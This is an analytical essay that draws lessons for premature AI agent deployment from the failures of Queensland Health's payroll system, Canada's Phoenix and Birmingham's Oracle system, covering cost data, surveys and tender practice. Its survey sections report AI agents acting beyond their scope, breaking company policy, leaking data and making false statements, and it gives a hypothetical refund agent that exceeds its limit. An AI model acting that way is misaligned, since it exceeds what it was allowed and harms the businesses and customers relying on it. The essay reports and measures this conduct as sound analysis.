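# What failures of large enterprise software rollouts predict about premature AI agent deployment

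## What a large software rollout involves, and what makes an AI agent deployment premature

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software runs an organisation's finance, payroll, purchasing and stock from one shared set of data. Many large companies and governments depend on such systems, and some switched to a new one before it worked, leaving staff unpaid or accounts that nobody could trust. Judges and auditors have examined several of these failures in enough detail to show who decided what, when, and on what information. Organisations now face a comparable decision about AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, with some freedom to choose the steps. The ERP failures are relevant to this decision only to the extent that they were caused by how organisations buy, test and launch software, rather than by problems specific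 to payroll.

### What an ERP system does

The point of an ERP system is shared data. When a clerk in a hospital storeroom records a delivery of gloves, the system raises the stock count, matches the supplier's invoice to the order and enters the debt in the accounts, without anyone retyping the figures. Payroll works similarly. The system takes hours from the roster, applies the rules on overtime and allowances, deducts tax, then pays the employee and charges the cost to the department's budget. This saves labour, but a wrong rule at the start produces wrong pay, tax and budgets for everyone it covers. The organisation also can't stop payroll while it fixes the problem, because it has to pay its staff on the usual day.

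### Three documented cases

In December 2007, IBM signed a contract worth A$98 million to give many departments of the Australian state of Queensland the same software. The state later reduced the contract to a new payroll system for Queensland Health, which runs the state's public hospitals. The system went live on 14 March 2010, and about 78,000 staff depended on it for their pay. *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013), the official inquiry's report, put the system's forecast cost at about A$1.2 billion over the next eight years.

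Canada's federal government built Phoenix to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies about C$22 billion a year. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), 34 departments moved to Phoenix on 24 February 2016 and the other 67 on 21 April. The initiative, which included a new central pay office in Miramichi, New Brunswick, had a budget of C$310 million, including C$155 million for the software and excluding repairs. By the end of June 2017, errors had left more than C$520 million in pay outstanding, counting both overpayments and underpayments.

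Birmingham City Council serves more than 1.1 million people and is the largest local authority in Europe. Queensland Health and Canada replaced only their payroll systems, but Birmingham replaced a full ERP system covering finance, purchasing, personnel and pay. It chose Oracle Fusion, an internet-based package, and planned to have it running by February 2021 for about £19 million, including a £1 million reserve for surprises, according to The Stack's *Cost of Birmingham's botched SAP to Oracle migration continues to balloon*. The system went live in April 2022. The council later decided to reinstall it from scratch, and the rebuilt version went live in August 2026, according to Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026).

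Estimates of the cost of Birmingham's system vary widely, mostly because they include different costs. The news article *Birmingham City Council’s IT chaos as costs soar to £109m* adds the original £19 million to the £90 million overrun that the council's auditor, Grant Thornton, expected. A later figure, £144 million, is a forecast. Carol Culley, the council's finance director, said it covers the first installation, support for the live system and the second installation, from 2018-19 through to the 2027-28 budget (Brock, *Councillor slams ‘lack of respect’ over delay*, 2026).

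The largest estimate, £216.5 million, comes from *Value for money and accountability* (Brackley and Leaver, 2024), written by two accounting academics at the University of Sheffield and commissioned by three trade unions. They counted £131 million of direct costs up to April 2026 and £85.5 million of indirect costs: £69 million of planned savings that the council wrote off, and the rest in uncollected local taxes. How much of the indirect costs the software caused is a matter of judgement. The newest official figure, which programme director Philip Macpherson gave the council's audit committee in late November 2026, is £128.1 million for the two attempts at installation. Novaknown calculates that this is 6.4 times the sum in the 2019 business case. The official figure is close to the direct costs that Brackley and Leaver expected, so the serious disagreement is about the indirect losses.

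### The stages of a rollout

A rollout starts with a business case, which compares the new system's expected costs and benefits. Canada's government expected its Phoenix pay system to save about C$70 million a year, in good part by replacing about 1,200 pay advisers' positions with 550 at the central office. Often the old system is also due to lose its supplier's support. The supplier of Queensland Health's earlier payroll system had announced it would stop servicing the product after June 2008. SAP, the German company whose software Birmingham's council used, had said it would end support for the council's version by 2025, a date it later moved to 2027.

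The customer then signs a contract, or more often several. The vendor sells the software, and the customer hires a firm called a system integrator to configure and install it. In Birmingham, Oracle was the vendor, Insight and its partner Evosys did the integration, and two further firms handled data migration and change management, according to Computer Weekly's *Auditor*. Queensland wanted a single "prime contractor" instead. Its technology agency wrote to ten companies in July 2007, heard back from four, received three full offers and signed with IBM that December.

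Configuration means fitting a general product to one customer by entering pay grades, approval limits, tax codes and many other settings. Where the product cannot do what the customer wants, either the customer changes its way of working or somebody writes extra code. Birmingham's stated principle was "adopt, not adapt", meaning that it would use the software as built and change the council to suit it. Canada planned from the start to customise its payroll product, PeopleSoft, and listed 984 functions that its pay advisers would need at launch. Someone has to check extra code, and often rewrite it, whenever the vendor upgrades the product.

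Data migration, which moves the old records into the new system, is harder than it sounds. Twenty years of supplier accounts will contain duplicates, firms that have closed, and debts that nobody expects to collect. When Birmingham prepared its second installation, it had to check the balances it was carrying over, including those of old debtors.

The integrator first tests single functions, then whether the parts work together, then whether the system can complete a full pay run in the time available. In user acceptance testing, the people who will use the system try it on realistic work before go-live. Parallel running means operating the old and new systems side by side and comparing their results. It suits payroll well because the old system provides a result to check against for nearly every employee. A pilot is a limited trial in real conditions before general use. Canada planned a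 pilot of Phoenix in one department, then cancelled it.

Few organisations test everything before launch, and they don't need to. SMBC, a council introducing Oracle Fusion, ranked the reports that staff draw from the system in four bands of priority. It aimed to have the top two ready for user acceptance testing, test the third before go-live, and leave the fourth until hypercare, the period of close support after go-live. It similarly divided its training between key users, professional users and people who need the system only occasionally, for instance to look up a payslip.

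Go-live is when an organisation starts to depend on the new system for real work. If it goes badly, the organisation may attempt a rollback, a return to the earlier system or way of working. Rolling back payroll gets harder after every pay run, because someone has to carry each change made in the new system back into the old one. Support continues for as long as the system is in use and can be far larger than the earlier stages. Queensland Health's payroll system eventually worked, but Chesterman found that it took about 1,000 employees to process the data for each fortnight's pay.

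### AI agents and how they enter a company

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to a program that gives it an instruction, a list of tools and a way to call them. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request and returns the result as new text, and the model then writes its next request. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit the developer set.

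An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the agent looks up the order, checks its date against the returns policy, perhaps asks for a photograph, refunds the money through the payment system and sends a reply. Conventional refund software follows steps that a programmer set. The agent may ask for a photograph in one case and not in the next, without anyone having decided beforehand which cases need one. This makes it useful for complaints that fit no category, but also makes its behaviour harder to check in advance.

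The shop could buy the agent as a finished product, with a vendor, a contract and probably a sales presentation, much like an ERP system. Its engineers could build one on a model rented from an AI company. Or the agent could be a new feature of the customer-service software the shop already pays for, which an administrator could turn on in an afternoon. Then there may be no business case, no new contract and nobody responsible for asking about testing.

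Most stages of an ERP rollout still have a counterpart in an agent deployment, though this is an inference from the comparison, not a finding about how companies behave. Configuration becomes writing instructions and setting permissions, such as a rule that the agent may refund up to £50 without asking. Data migration becomes giving the agent access to the shop's orders and policies. The written policy will be incomplete because the refund clerks have a good deal of institutional knowledge, which is what staff know about how the work is really done, much of it unwritten, such as which courier breaks kettles and which regular customer always gets the benefit of the doubt. For user acceptance testing, the clerks could judge the agent's proposals on real complaints. For parallel running, the agent could draft decisions for a month while the clerks kept making the real ones. A pilot might cover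 only kitchen goods. A rollback would hand refunds back to the clerks, which is possible only if the shop still employs them.

Go-live can be hard to pinpoint for an AI agent, because people may hand over work to it gradually. Suppose a shop clerk approves every refund the agent proposes at first, then only those above £50, then none. The shop now depends on the agent, but there was no launch day and perhaps no meeting at which anyone could have objected.

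### When a deployment is premature

A deployment is premature when the system goes live before passing the tests that the organisation set, or that the stakes plainly called for, judged by what was known at the time. The outcome therefore doesn't determine whether a deployment was premature. If a shop requires its agent to match experienced clerks on 98 per cent of past complaints, but launches it at 93 per cent because Christmas is coming, the launch is premature even if nothing goes wrong. If the agent meets a sensible standard and later fails against a kind of fraud that nobody had seen before, the launch was not premature.

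Phoenix shows how an auditor can apply such a standard. The Auditor General of Canada found that the department in charge knew of many critical weaknesses before launch, including that Phoenix could not process retroactive pay, and judged them serious enough that the launch should not have gone ahead. Other weaknesses emerged only once people were using the system. It would be unfair to fault the decision just because these appeared later, and the Auditor General did not. He criticised the lack of proper testing and a pilot, which would have been the way to look for them. Not knowing about a weakness does not excuse an organisation that skipped the ordinary ways of finding out.

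The clause about stakes matters most where an organisation has set easy tests or none. If the refund agent handles 100 test complaints without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence (the limit is roughly 3/*n* after *n* faultless trials), assuming the test complaints are a fair sample of the real ones. At 10,000 refunds a month, 3 per cent is 300 mistakes. A shop might reasonably accept that, since most of the mistakes would be small and customers would report the ones that hurt them, but the same evidence would not be enough for an agent that approves wages.

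Birmingham's second attempt shows an alternative to a premature launch, although delay alone does not prove good judgement. In early 2026 the council postponed the launch from April to July, and a cabinet member, Saima Suleman, called the decision "based on evidence of readiness, not optimism or momentum". Computer Weekly's *Birmingham Oracle project* quotes Thomas Foster of Grant Thornton telling councillors that a lapse in governance standards was a greater risk than further delay. The system went live in August, and the programme director said there were no faults serious enough to stop it.

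A failure can be a useful warning shot if it is serious enough to reveal a danger and small enough to recover from. Explaining a failure away means attributing it to a cause that leaves the original decision and practice unchanged. If the refund agent pays 400 customers twice over a weekend, the shop might ask why its tests missed the fault, or it might blame one badly worded instruction, correct the wording and carry on. The narrow explanation is sometimes right, which is partly why outsiders find it hard to tell when a failure is being explained away.

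### What could carry over

Three notorious failures show what can cause a rollout to fail, but they don't give a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. A cause is a better guide to agent deployments if it would work the same way whatever the software. A buyer who cannot judge a product has to rely on the seller. Testing comes late in the schedule, so delays before a fixed launch date leave less time for it. Managers face consequences immediately for reporting bad news but only later for staying silent. Experienced staff may leave once a business case has counted their salaries as savings. Several of these causes stem from escalation of commitment, which is continuing to invest in a failing course of action because of what has already been spent or promised.

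None of these pressures is specific to payroll, which is a reason to expect them again with AI agents. But some of them may take years and hundreds of millions in spending to build up, as in a seven-year government project, while an administrator can switch on a refund agent in an afternoon and perhaps switch it off by the evening. Which features of the ERP failures should recur with AI agents, and why?

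## How often IT projects and AI agent rollouts go wrong

Records of thousands of ordinary IT projects provide a base rate, at least for overspending, which three notorious failures cannot. Most of those projects cost roughly what their owners expected, but a small share cost many times more. The evidence on AI agents is much weaker. Most of it comes from surveys that software vendors commissioned, and the failure rates they report range from 31 to 98 per cent, depending largely on what counted as a failure.

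### Most projects stay near budget, and a few cost many times more

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) draws on records of 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and cost US$56.5 billion in total. About half of the records came from US federal agencies, through freedom of information requests. The rest came from 29 organisations that agreed to share their records, some of them consulting firms with many clients. For 4,677 projects, the researchers could divide the actual cost by the estimate in the final business case, so a ratio of 2.0 means that a project cost twice its estimate.

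The median ratio was 1.0, but the mean was 1.8 because a few projects had enormous overruns. The largest relative overrun was on a small job to customise a workflow, which had a budget of US$1,500 and cost US$425,000.

The article's figure of 26.5 per cent of observations above 2.0 is the share of over-budget IT projects that cost more than twice their estimate, though a reader could easily take it as the share of all IT projects. A year later, *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) gave the counts behind the percentage. Of the 4,677 projects, 1,870 went over budget, and 495 of these cost more than twice their estimate. Those 495 are 10.6 per cent of all the projects, which is the figure that matters to somebody approving a new one.

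Among IT projects that cost more than twice their budget, the overruns roughly follow a power law, which means that the share of projects above a threshold shrinks by the same factor each time the threshold doubles. A project that has cost more than twice its budget may well go on to cost four or eight times its budget, whereas a man who is over two metres tall is probably only slightly over.

The formula that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted gives the density of projects at each ratio *x*:

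f(x) = 0.65 × (x/2)^(−2.3), for x above 2

To find the chance of exceeding some ratio, one adds up the density from that point onwards. This lowers the exponent by one, from 2.3 to 1.3:

P(ratio above x, given that it is above 2) = (x/2)^(−1.3)

The fitted curve implies that about 12 per cent of the projects that more than double their budgets, or (10/2)^(−1.3), should exceed ten times the budget. That is about 1.3 per cent of all projects. The true share is probably higher, because the projects beyond ten times lie above the curve. The exponent is also uncertain. Moving it one standard deviation either way, based on the researchers' resampling of the data, changes the 12 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent.

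Birmingham's cost was 6.4 times the sum in its business case. On the fitted curve, about one in 43 IT projects passes 6.4 times its budget, as do 22 per cent of those that pass twice their budget. An overrun like Birmingham's is therefore rare, but an organisation that runs dozens of IT projects could expect to see one.

The same curve implies an average ratio of about 8.7 for the projects above 2.0. That tenth of the projects contributes about half of the overall mean of 1.8, which explains why the mean is so far from the median. The estimates in the study typically included a reserve of at most 15 per cent, which covers an ordinary overrun but makes almost no difference to a project in the tail.

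### One faulty part can disturb many others

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that overruns have this shape because the parts of an IT system depend on each other. A fault in a part that nothing else depends on does not spread, but a late change to the overtime rules in a payroll system may force changes to the tax calculation, the payslips and the reports that use them, and each of those changes may affect other parts.

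They tested the idea in a computer simulation. Each simulated project had 300 components, each budgeted at one unit. About half had no links to other components, most of the rest had between one and five, one had 25 and one had 75. The program gave a random component an overrun of random size, up to 280 units, then passed the same overrun to every component that depended on it, and so on down the chain. The largest overrun would bring the project to about 1.9 times its budget if nothing depended on the faulty component, and to about 72 times if 75 others did.

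Over 5,000 runs, the simulated overruns had a power-law tail with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data. This makes the explanation plausible, but the support is weaker than it looks because the simulated tail began at about 29 times the budget, while the real one began at twice the budget. The researchers also built in the two highly connected components based on earlier studies of company systems, and took the limit of 280 from the worst project in their own data. They acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism on real projects.

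If the explanation is right, the number of systems that rely on a piece of software matters more than its price. An agent that only drafts replies for a clerk could fail without affecting much else, while one that changes supplier records could cause errors in payments, stock and accounts. This is an inference from IT projects, since the study didn't include AI agents.

### ERP projects did better than their reputation

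The 1,612 ERP projects in the sample cost a mean of 1.3 times their budgets and a median of 0.9 times. Human resources systems, the nearest category to the Queensland and Canadian payroll projects, had a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.0. Both categories had lower average overruns than the whole sample. ERP projects still had extreme overruns, including one that cost about 80 times its estimate. The tails of the cost distributions showed no statistically significant difference between project types.

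These figures are evidence against the common view that ERP projects are exceptionally prone to failure. They are less reassuring for an organisation the size of Birmingham, because most of the projects were small. The median ERP budget was about US$0.5 million, so many of the projects were probably additions to an existing system or installations in one part of a business. The tails looked alike when the researchers divided all the IT projects into three groups by budget, but even the top third of such a sample contains many modest projects. The article's text puts ERP at 19 per cent of the projects, while its counts imply 34 per cent, and the discrepancy is unexplained.

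The sample probably makes IT projects look better than they are. It leaves out abandoned projects, because few organisations keep final figures for them. Of the 367 firms the researchers approached, only 29 agreed to take part, and a firm that tracks its costs and will show them to outsiders is likely to be better run than most. Overruns showed no statistically significant decline over the 13 years the data cover.

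Cost is also not a measure of whether the system worked. The study counted the cost of delivering a system and excluded later operation and maintenance. A payroll system that was delivered on budget and then paid thousands of people wrongly would show no overrun. The study's method would also leave out most of Queensland Health's forecast A$1.2 billion, which was for running the system over the following eight years. The study is good evidence of how often projects overspend, but almost none of how often organisations go live too early.

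### Comparing IT with dams, railways and the Olympics

Three of the researchers and two others later compared IT with other kinds of project in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025). According to a summary by Percival, who writes a newsletter on organisational transformation, the comparison covered 11,011 projects of 23 types, including 5,360 IT projects. Only 41 per cent of the IT projects went over budget, against 97 per cent of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games. But 18 per cent of them went more than 50 per cent over budget, and among those the average overrun was 453 per cent, the highest for any project type.

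The later article gives IT a tail exponent of 0.92, the only one below 1 among the 23 types. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 2.3, which is the exponent of the density. The 0.92 is the exponent of the probability of exceeding a threshold, which is always one lower. In the earlier convention the new figure is 1.92, which is worse than 2.3, but by much less than 0.92 would be.

That is still a fatter tail. For projects that end above twice their budget, the two curves imply the following shares:

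| Final cost | Share on the 2022 curve | Share on the 2025 curve |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4 times budget | 41% | 53% |
| More than 10 times budget | 12% | 23% |
| More than 20 times budget | 5% | 12% |

The difference also matters theoretically, because a distribution with a density exponent below 2 has no finite mean. Any sample of projects has an average, but as the sample grows, new extreme cases keep pushing that average up, and it never settles. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had already found exponents below 2 in parts of the earlier tail.

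The comparison is not exact, because the tail starts at 1.5 times the budget in the later study and at twice the budget in the earlier one. The two IT samples are also so similar in size that they probably share many projects, and if they do, the second study does not independently confirm the first. Still, both studies find that about two in five projects go over budget, and that for a small group of projects the average is a poor guide to what might happen.

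### Why "70 per cent of ERP projects fail" is a weak claim

Consultants and software vendors often write that 70 per cent of ERP projects fail, usually without naming a sample or defining failure. The claim is hard to reconcile with the cost data. The median ERP ratio was 0.9, so at most half of the completed ERP projects went over budget. Even if every overrun counts as a failure, including one of 1 per cent, organisations would also have to abandon at least 40 per cent of the ERP projects they started for the failure rate to reach 70 per cent. Perhaps failure means something else, such as benefits that never arrived, but then anyone making the claim should say how those benefits were measured.

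The common belief that IT projects usually fail comes largely from the Chaos reports of the Standish Group, an American research firm. In 1994 Standish reported that 16 per cent of projects succeeded, 31 per cent failed outright and the other 53 per cent were "challenged". It counted a project as successful only if it finished on time, within budget and with all the functions originally specified.

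J. Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef criticised these definitions in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), applying them to their own data on 5,457 forecasts for 1,211 projects. Their central objection was that Standish's definitions compare results with forecasts but count errors in only one direction. The definitions therefore class a project that costs half its estimate as a success, even though the estimate was badly wrong, but not a project that exceeds an excellent estimate by 2 per cent.

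If a manager's estimates are honest and are too low as often as they are too high, half of the manager's projects will miss their budgets and half will miss their deadlines. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, three-quarters of the projects will miss at least one target and so will not count as successes. A manager who doubles every estimate will look much better. Eveleens and Verhoef concluded that the figures mislead readers and encourage bad estimating, and that an average across organisations with different estimating habits has no clear meaning.

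A failure rate should include abandoned projects, and Standish tried to count them, unlike the power-law study. But Standish's other categories depend heavily on how people estimate, so a high failure rate could come from bad projects or from estimates without padding.

### AI projects that bring no profit or never launch

Similar problems affect the figures on AI. Probably the best known, from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots fail. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) reports that this figure was based on 150 interviews, about 350 survey responses and 300 deployments. A pilot counted as a failure if it had no measurable effect on profit and loss. A shop could find that a refund agent worked well in a two-month trial on kitchen goods, yet see no effect in its annual accounts. The figure can support the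 claim that few companies could show a financial return from their early generative AI projects, but it doesn't measure how many of those systems malfunctioned. It also covers generative AI in general, not only agents.

Costa, who works for the IT services company HCLTech, bases a theory on the 95 per cent figure. He describes six stages that a project must survive, from choosing a model to earning money, and correctly notes that losses at each stage would leave only a small percentage at the end. If 60 per cent of projects survived each stage, for example, about 5 per cent would survive all six. But Costa says that his rates for each stage are illustrative, and other rates could produce almost any result, so their agreement with the 95 per cent figure adds no evidence for it.

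Another common claim is that more than 80 per cent of AI projects fail, about twice the rate of other IT projects. People often attribute it to RAND, an American research institute, which interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. Such interviews can reveal causes that outsiders would miss, but they cannot measure how often projects fail. In *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase*, McClure and Gerdau (2026) introduce the 80 per cent as an estimate, but soon afterwards call it "the 80% failure rate" in a chart caption.

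Of the industry interviewees in RAND's study, 84 per cent named leadership problems as the main cause of failure. Later in their article, McClure and Gerdau write as though leadership had caused 84 per cent of failures. RAND's figure reflects what engineers think of their managers. The engineers may be right, and their complaint resembles what inquiries have found about ERP projects, but executives would probably have given a different account. The interviews are best used as a source of possible causes to check.

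S&P Global, a financial information company, surveyed more than 1,000 firms and found that the share that had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17 to 42 per cent in a year. That is a large change, although a company that tried two small ideas and dropped both counts as much as one that dropped 50 large projects. More recently, Hale (2026) reported in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* that more than half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. This does not show a rise from 42 per cent, because abandoning some projects is a much lower bar than abandoning most of them.

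Neither figure is evidence of premature deployment. A company that ends a project before launch because of bad test results has used the tests as intended. A high abandonment rate may mean that companies start AI projects carelessly, or that they are willing to stop them. Surveys could distinguish these explanations only if they recorded why each company stopped and at what stage.

Gartner, an influential company that sells technology research and advice, forecasts that more than 40 per cent of AI agent projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027 because of high costs and unclear results, according to ITmedia's *「AI投資の4割が頓挫する」現実* (2026). ITmedia presents the forecast alongside an interview with the head of Genesys, which sells customer-service software. The forecast has no sample of outcomes and nobody can check it until 2028, so treating the 40 per cent as the present failure rate of agents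 is a mistake.

### AI agents that companies withdrew or had to correct

Surveys about agents already in use are more relevant to premature deployment. In one by Sinch, 74 per cent of companies with a live customer-service agent had shut one down or rolled it back. Sinch sells the messaging and voice services that such agents use.

According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), an outside panel company recruited 2,527 managers and executives in ten countries in January 2026. All were responsible for AI in customer communications at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The survey excluded organisations that neither used such AI nor planned to. Sinch paid for the research but says it did not recruit the respondents or direct the findings. Sixty-two per cent of the organisations had agents in production, so the 74 per cent should be based on roughly 1,570 answers,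 a good size for a survey of this type.

Respondents to the survey in Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) said whether a deployed agent had "ever" been rolled back or shut down because of a governance failure, so one withdrawal of one agent was enough for a yes. About 31 per cent said yes because of leaked data, 21 per cent because of false statements or risk to the brand, 17 per cent because nobody could audit the agent, and 6 per cent for another governance reason. The survey didn't measure how long the agent was out of use or whether any customer suffered.

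The share of companies that have had a rollback can therefore be far higher than the share of agents rolled back. Suppose each company ran ten agents, each with the same independent chance of a rollback. A 13 per cent chance per agent would be enough for about 74 per cent of companies to have had at least one rollback. If each company ran only one agent, the chance per agent would be 74 per cent. Without knowing how many agents each company ran, readers of the survey cannot distinguish between these two cases.

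The rollback rate was higher, 81 per cent, among companies that called their guardrails (the rules and checks that limit what an agent can do) fully mature. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which lets these companies notice failures that others miss. This is reasonable, but some companies may have built better guardrails after a rollback, and others may have run more agents for longer. A rollback can also be a good sign, since it means somebody noticed the problem and the company still had another way to do the work.

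Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) concludes that satisfaction with communications infrastructure is the best predictor of success with AI, a conclusion that favours Sinch's business. The evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between this satisfaction and companies' confidence in their AI deployment. But the same article reports that confidence is not associated with fewer failures. If so, the correlation does not show whether better infrastructure would prevent a rollback.

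Harris Poll surveyed 685 chief information officers (CIOs), the executives in charge of a company's IT, in eight countries for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (The News International, 2026) reports that 53 per cent of British CIOs had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31 per cent across all eight countries. If the national samples were equal in size, Britain's would have been about 86 people, giving its figure a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two figures, assuming that each sample was representative.

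The answers may miss many incidents, because only 49 per cent of the British CIOs said they could produce a record of what an agent had done. CIOs may also have reasons not to disclose incidents. Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026* (2026) describes an earlier Harris Poll of 600 CIOs, in which 74 per cent said their role would be at risk if AI did not bring measurable gains within two years. On the other hand, "broke company policy" could include a trivial breach that annoyed one customer.

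In Sinch's European survey, by contrast, 38 per cent of British respondents reported no rollbacks, and Sinch calls Britain the region's most stable market. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because a company can catch an agent breaking its policy, correct the instructions and leave the agent running. That company would count towards Dataiku's 53 per cent without having a rollback to report. The surveys don't show whether Britain has more breaches than other countries, fewer withdrawals after a breach, or CIOs who are more willing to admit to problems.

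Other 2026 surveys spread even further:

- Economist Enterprise, with support from the data-security company Rubrik, surveyed more than 800 business decision-makers whose organisations all had live agents. It found that 98 per cent had experienced a disruptive incident related to an agent.
- Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*, reported a figure from ServiceNow, a vendor of business software, for security incidents in the last year.
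- Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reported a survey by the analyst firm EMA about agents that went beyond their intended scope.
- DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported research by Gravitee, which sells tools for managing software connections and agents.

Averaging these rates or arranging them into a trend would be wrong because the surveys define failure differently. If the shop's agent refunds £60 when its limit is £50, it has acted beyond its scope and broken a policy in a way that cost the business money. But nobody has stolen data, and the shop may see no reason to withdraw the agent. The same event therefore counts as a failure in two surveys and perhaps in none of the others.

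A sponsor can also influence a survey without falsifying anything. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 445 IT and security professionals and helped write the questions, while the alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. A company that sells protection against incidents has an obvious interest in defining them broadly. The surveys do show that many large organisations with live agents report having had to correct or withdraw one. They don't show what share of agents fail, how serious the failures were, or how many of the agents went live before they were ready.

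### Why failures alone cannot identify a cause

Better counts of failures would not explain why some rollouts fail. Official inquiries provide the most detailed evidence on causes, but governments commission them after disasters. Even if nine out of ten inquiries found that managers had shortened testing, that would not show that short testing causes disasters, because managers of successful projects may shorten testing just as often without being investigated.

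Suppose that 1,000 organisations introduce new systems, 100 of them fail badly, and inquiries find that 90 of those 100 had shortened their testing. Suppose also that 810 of the 900 successful organisations had shortened theirs. Then 90 of the 900 organisations that shortened testing failed, as did 10 of the 100 that tested fully. Both failure rates are 10 per cent, so shortening the testing made no difference.

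Now suppose that only 180 of the successful organisations had shortened their testing. Of the 270 organisations that shortened it, 90 (33 per cent) would have failed, compared with 10 of the 730 (1.4 per cent) that tested fully. Short testing would then be a very strong warning sign. The inquiries would read the same in both cases because they would cover the same 100 failures. Telling the two cases apart requires finding out what the successful organisations did.

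The large cost study included successful projects, but it recorded costs and schedules, not how much testing each organisation had done or whether managers had ignored warnings. Sinch's survey included companies without rollbacks and found that rollbacks were more common among companies with more mature guardrails. This comparison can mislead because better guardrails may make failures easier to notice, or companies may have improved their guardrails after a failure. A convincing study would record each organisation's testing before launch, then follow all of them using the same definition of failure.

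Inquiries are useful because investigators can trace events inside a single project. They don't need a sample of successful projects to see how Phoenix's known inability to process retroactive pay would leave employees without money they were owed. They can also check whether a warning reached the decision-maker, and whether a cheaper or later option was available at the time. But an inquiry can't show how many other organisations launched with a known defect and avoided serious consequences.

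The failures available to investigators are also an unusual group. All three ERP cases here involve public bodies, whose accounts and decisions outsiders can demand to see. A private company with a bad payroll system may settle with its staff, replace the software and publish nothing. In the cost study, public projects had a mean ratio of 2.1 and private ones 1.4, but the tails did not differ significantly between federal projects and those from participating firms. Private firms therefore seem to be exposed to extreme failures too, but few of these will appear in the public record.

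## Vendor promises and the decision to buy

Earlier reviews of Queensland Health's payroll failure had not examined how the state chose IBM. Chesterman took evidence on the tender, including the bids, the score sheets and IBM's internal emails, so the case shows unusually clearly how a low price leads a buyer to commit. The sale of AI agents involves much the same incentives, although some pricing models could weaken them.

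### Why low bids win

A firm bidding for a software contract gains by promising a low price and an early delivery date, because buyers can compare these more easily than quality. The manager sponsoring the project inside the buyer's organisation wants them too, because a business case with small savings may never win approval, and a manager who doubts the vendor's figures has to ask for more money. The organisation often fixes its budget at this point and works out what it needs only after signing. It then pays extra for whatever the contract left out, because changing supplier would mean starting again.

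The winning bid can be too low even if every bidder is honest, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Suppose that a project will cost £100 million and that three firms estimate the cost independently. Their estimates are normally distributed around the true cost, with a standard deviation of £20 million. The lowest of the three will average about £83 million, so if a buyer always takes the lowest, projects will cost on average about 20 per cent more than the winning bid.

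### Queensland's tender

By early 2007 the state's plan to give its departments uniform finance and payroll software had stalled, with about A$108 million left to spend. Terry Burns, a consultant reviewing the programme, suggested handing it to a prime contractor. Chesterman found no evidence that anyone had analysed the idea. He thought senior officials had probably accepted it with relief because it passed the programme's problems to someone else.

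On 25 July Burns asked four companies for proposals in one short email, giving them 13 days to reply. On 9 August, two days after the replies arrived, a lawyer advised that they were too vague for the state to accept and that it needed a formal tender. The board in charge of the programme did not approve the change of approach until 16 August. The tender ran from 12 September to 8 October. All the bidders knew roughly how much money remained.

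| Bidder | Price in August 2007 | Price in October 2007 | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | A$156–190m | A$98m | Whole programme |
| Accenture | About A$175m | About A$176m | Whole programme |
| Logica | A$85–117m | A$118–120m | Finance only |

The evaluators scored each offer out of five, then divided the score by the price of the programme's first phase in millions of dollars. IBM's result was 3.38/78.5, or 0.043, and Accenture's was 3.31/123, or 0.027. Accenture would have lost even with a perfect score, since 5/123 is only 0.041. Using this formula also meant accepting each bidder's price as fact, although the state mainly needed to find out whether IBM could do the work for the price it quoted.

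The accountant who assessed the prices had never worked on a government tender. Nobody showed her the August proposals, so she didn't know that IBM's price had fallen by at least A$58 million in two months. Accenture had warned officials that the remaining budget would not cover the work. Officials had some reason to distrust this warning because it came from a bidder, but the other prices and the programme's history of overspending supported it.

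IBM also proposed using Workbrain, a rostering product, to interpret the state's complicated pay rules. The evaluators considered this risky because it was untried, and at first they preferred Accenture's bid. Burns urged them to reward innovation, and they raised IBM's scores on condition that other customers confirmed that the approach worked. They kept the higher scores even though they never got that confirmation.

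Chesterman called this intervention grossly improper and found that Burns had favoured IBM throughout. Burns denied it but admitted giving the company a "dry run" of its bid, according to iTnews' *IBM should never have been appointed, finds Qld payroll inquiry*. IBM employees had also used a confidential Accenture email about pricing and tried to see competitors' proposals, which officials had put on a shared drive by mistake. Chesterman thought this was enough to exclude IBM, but the officials running the tender did not know about it. He found nothing to suggest corruption. He thought IBM's low price was probably the critical factor in its selection, and that Burns's intervention might not have been enough without it.

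### How the price rose after signing

The state signed the contract on 5 December 2007, and the payroll system was due by 31 July 2008. IBM had about two weeks, later extended to four, to define what the system had to do. Queensland Health's staff worked under 12 industrial awards, which set minimum pay and conditions, and six further agreements. Together these produced more than 200 allowances and as many as 24,000 combinations of pay.

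Chesterman thought the best way to learn the requirements was to sit beside the payroll clerks and watch them prepare a fortnight's pay. IBM's team did not do this, apparently because there wasn't time. Instead, it started from the Department of Housing's system, which served a much smaller workforce and did no rostering.

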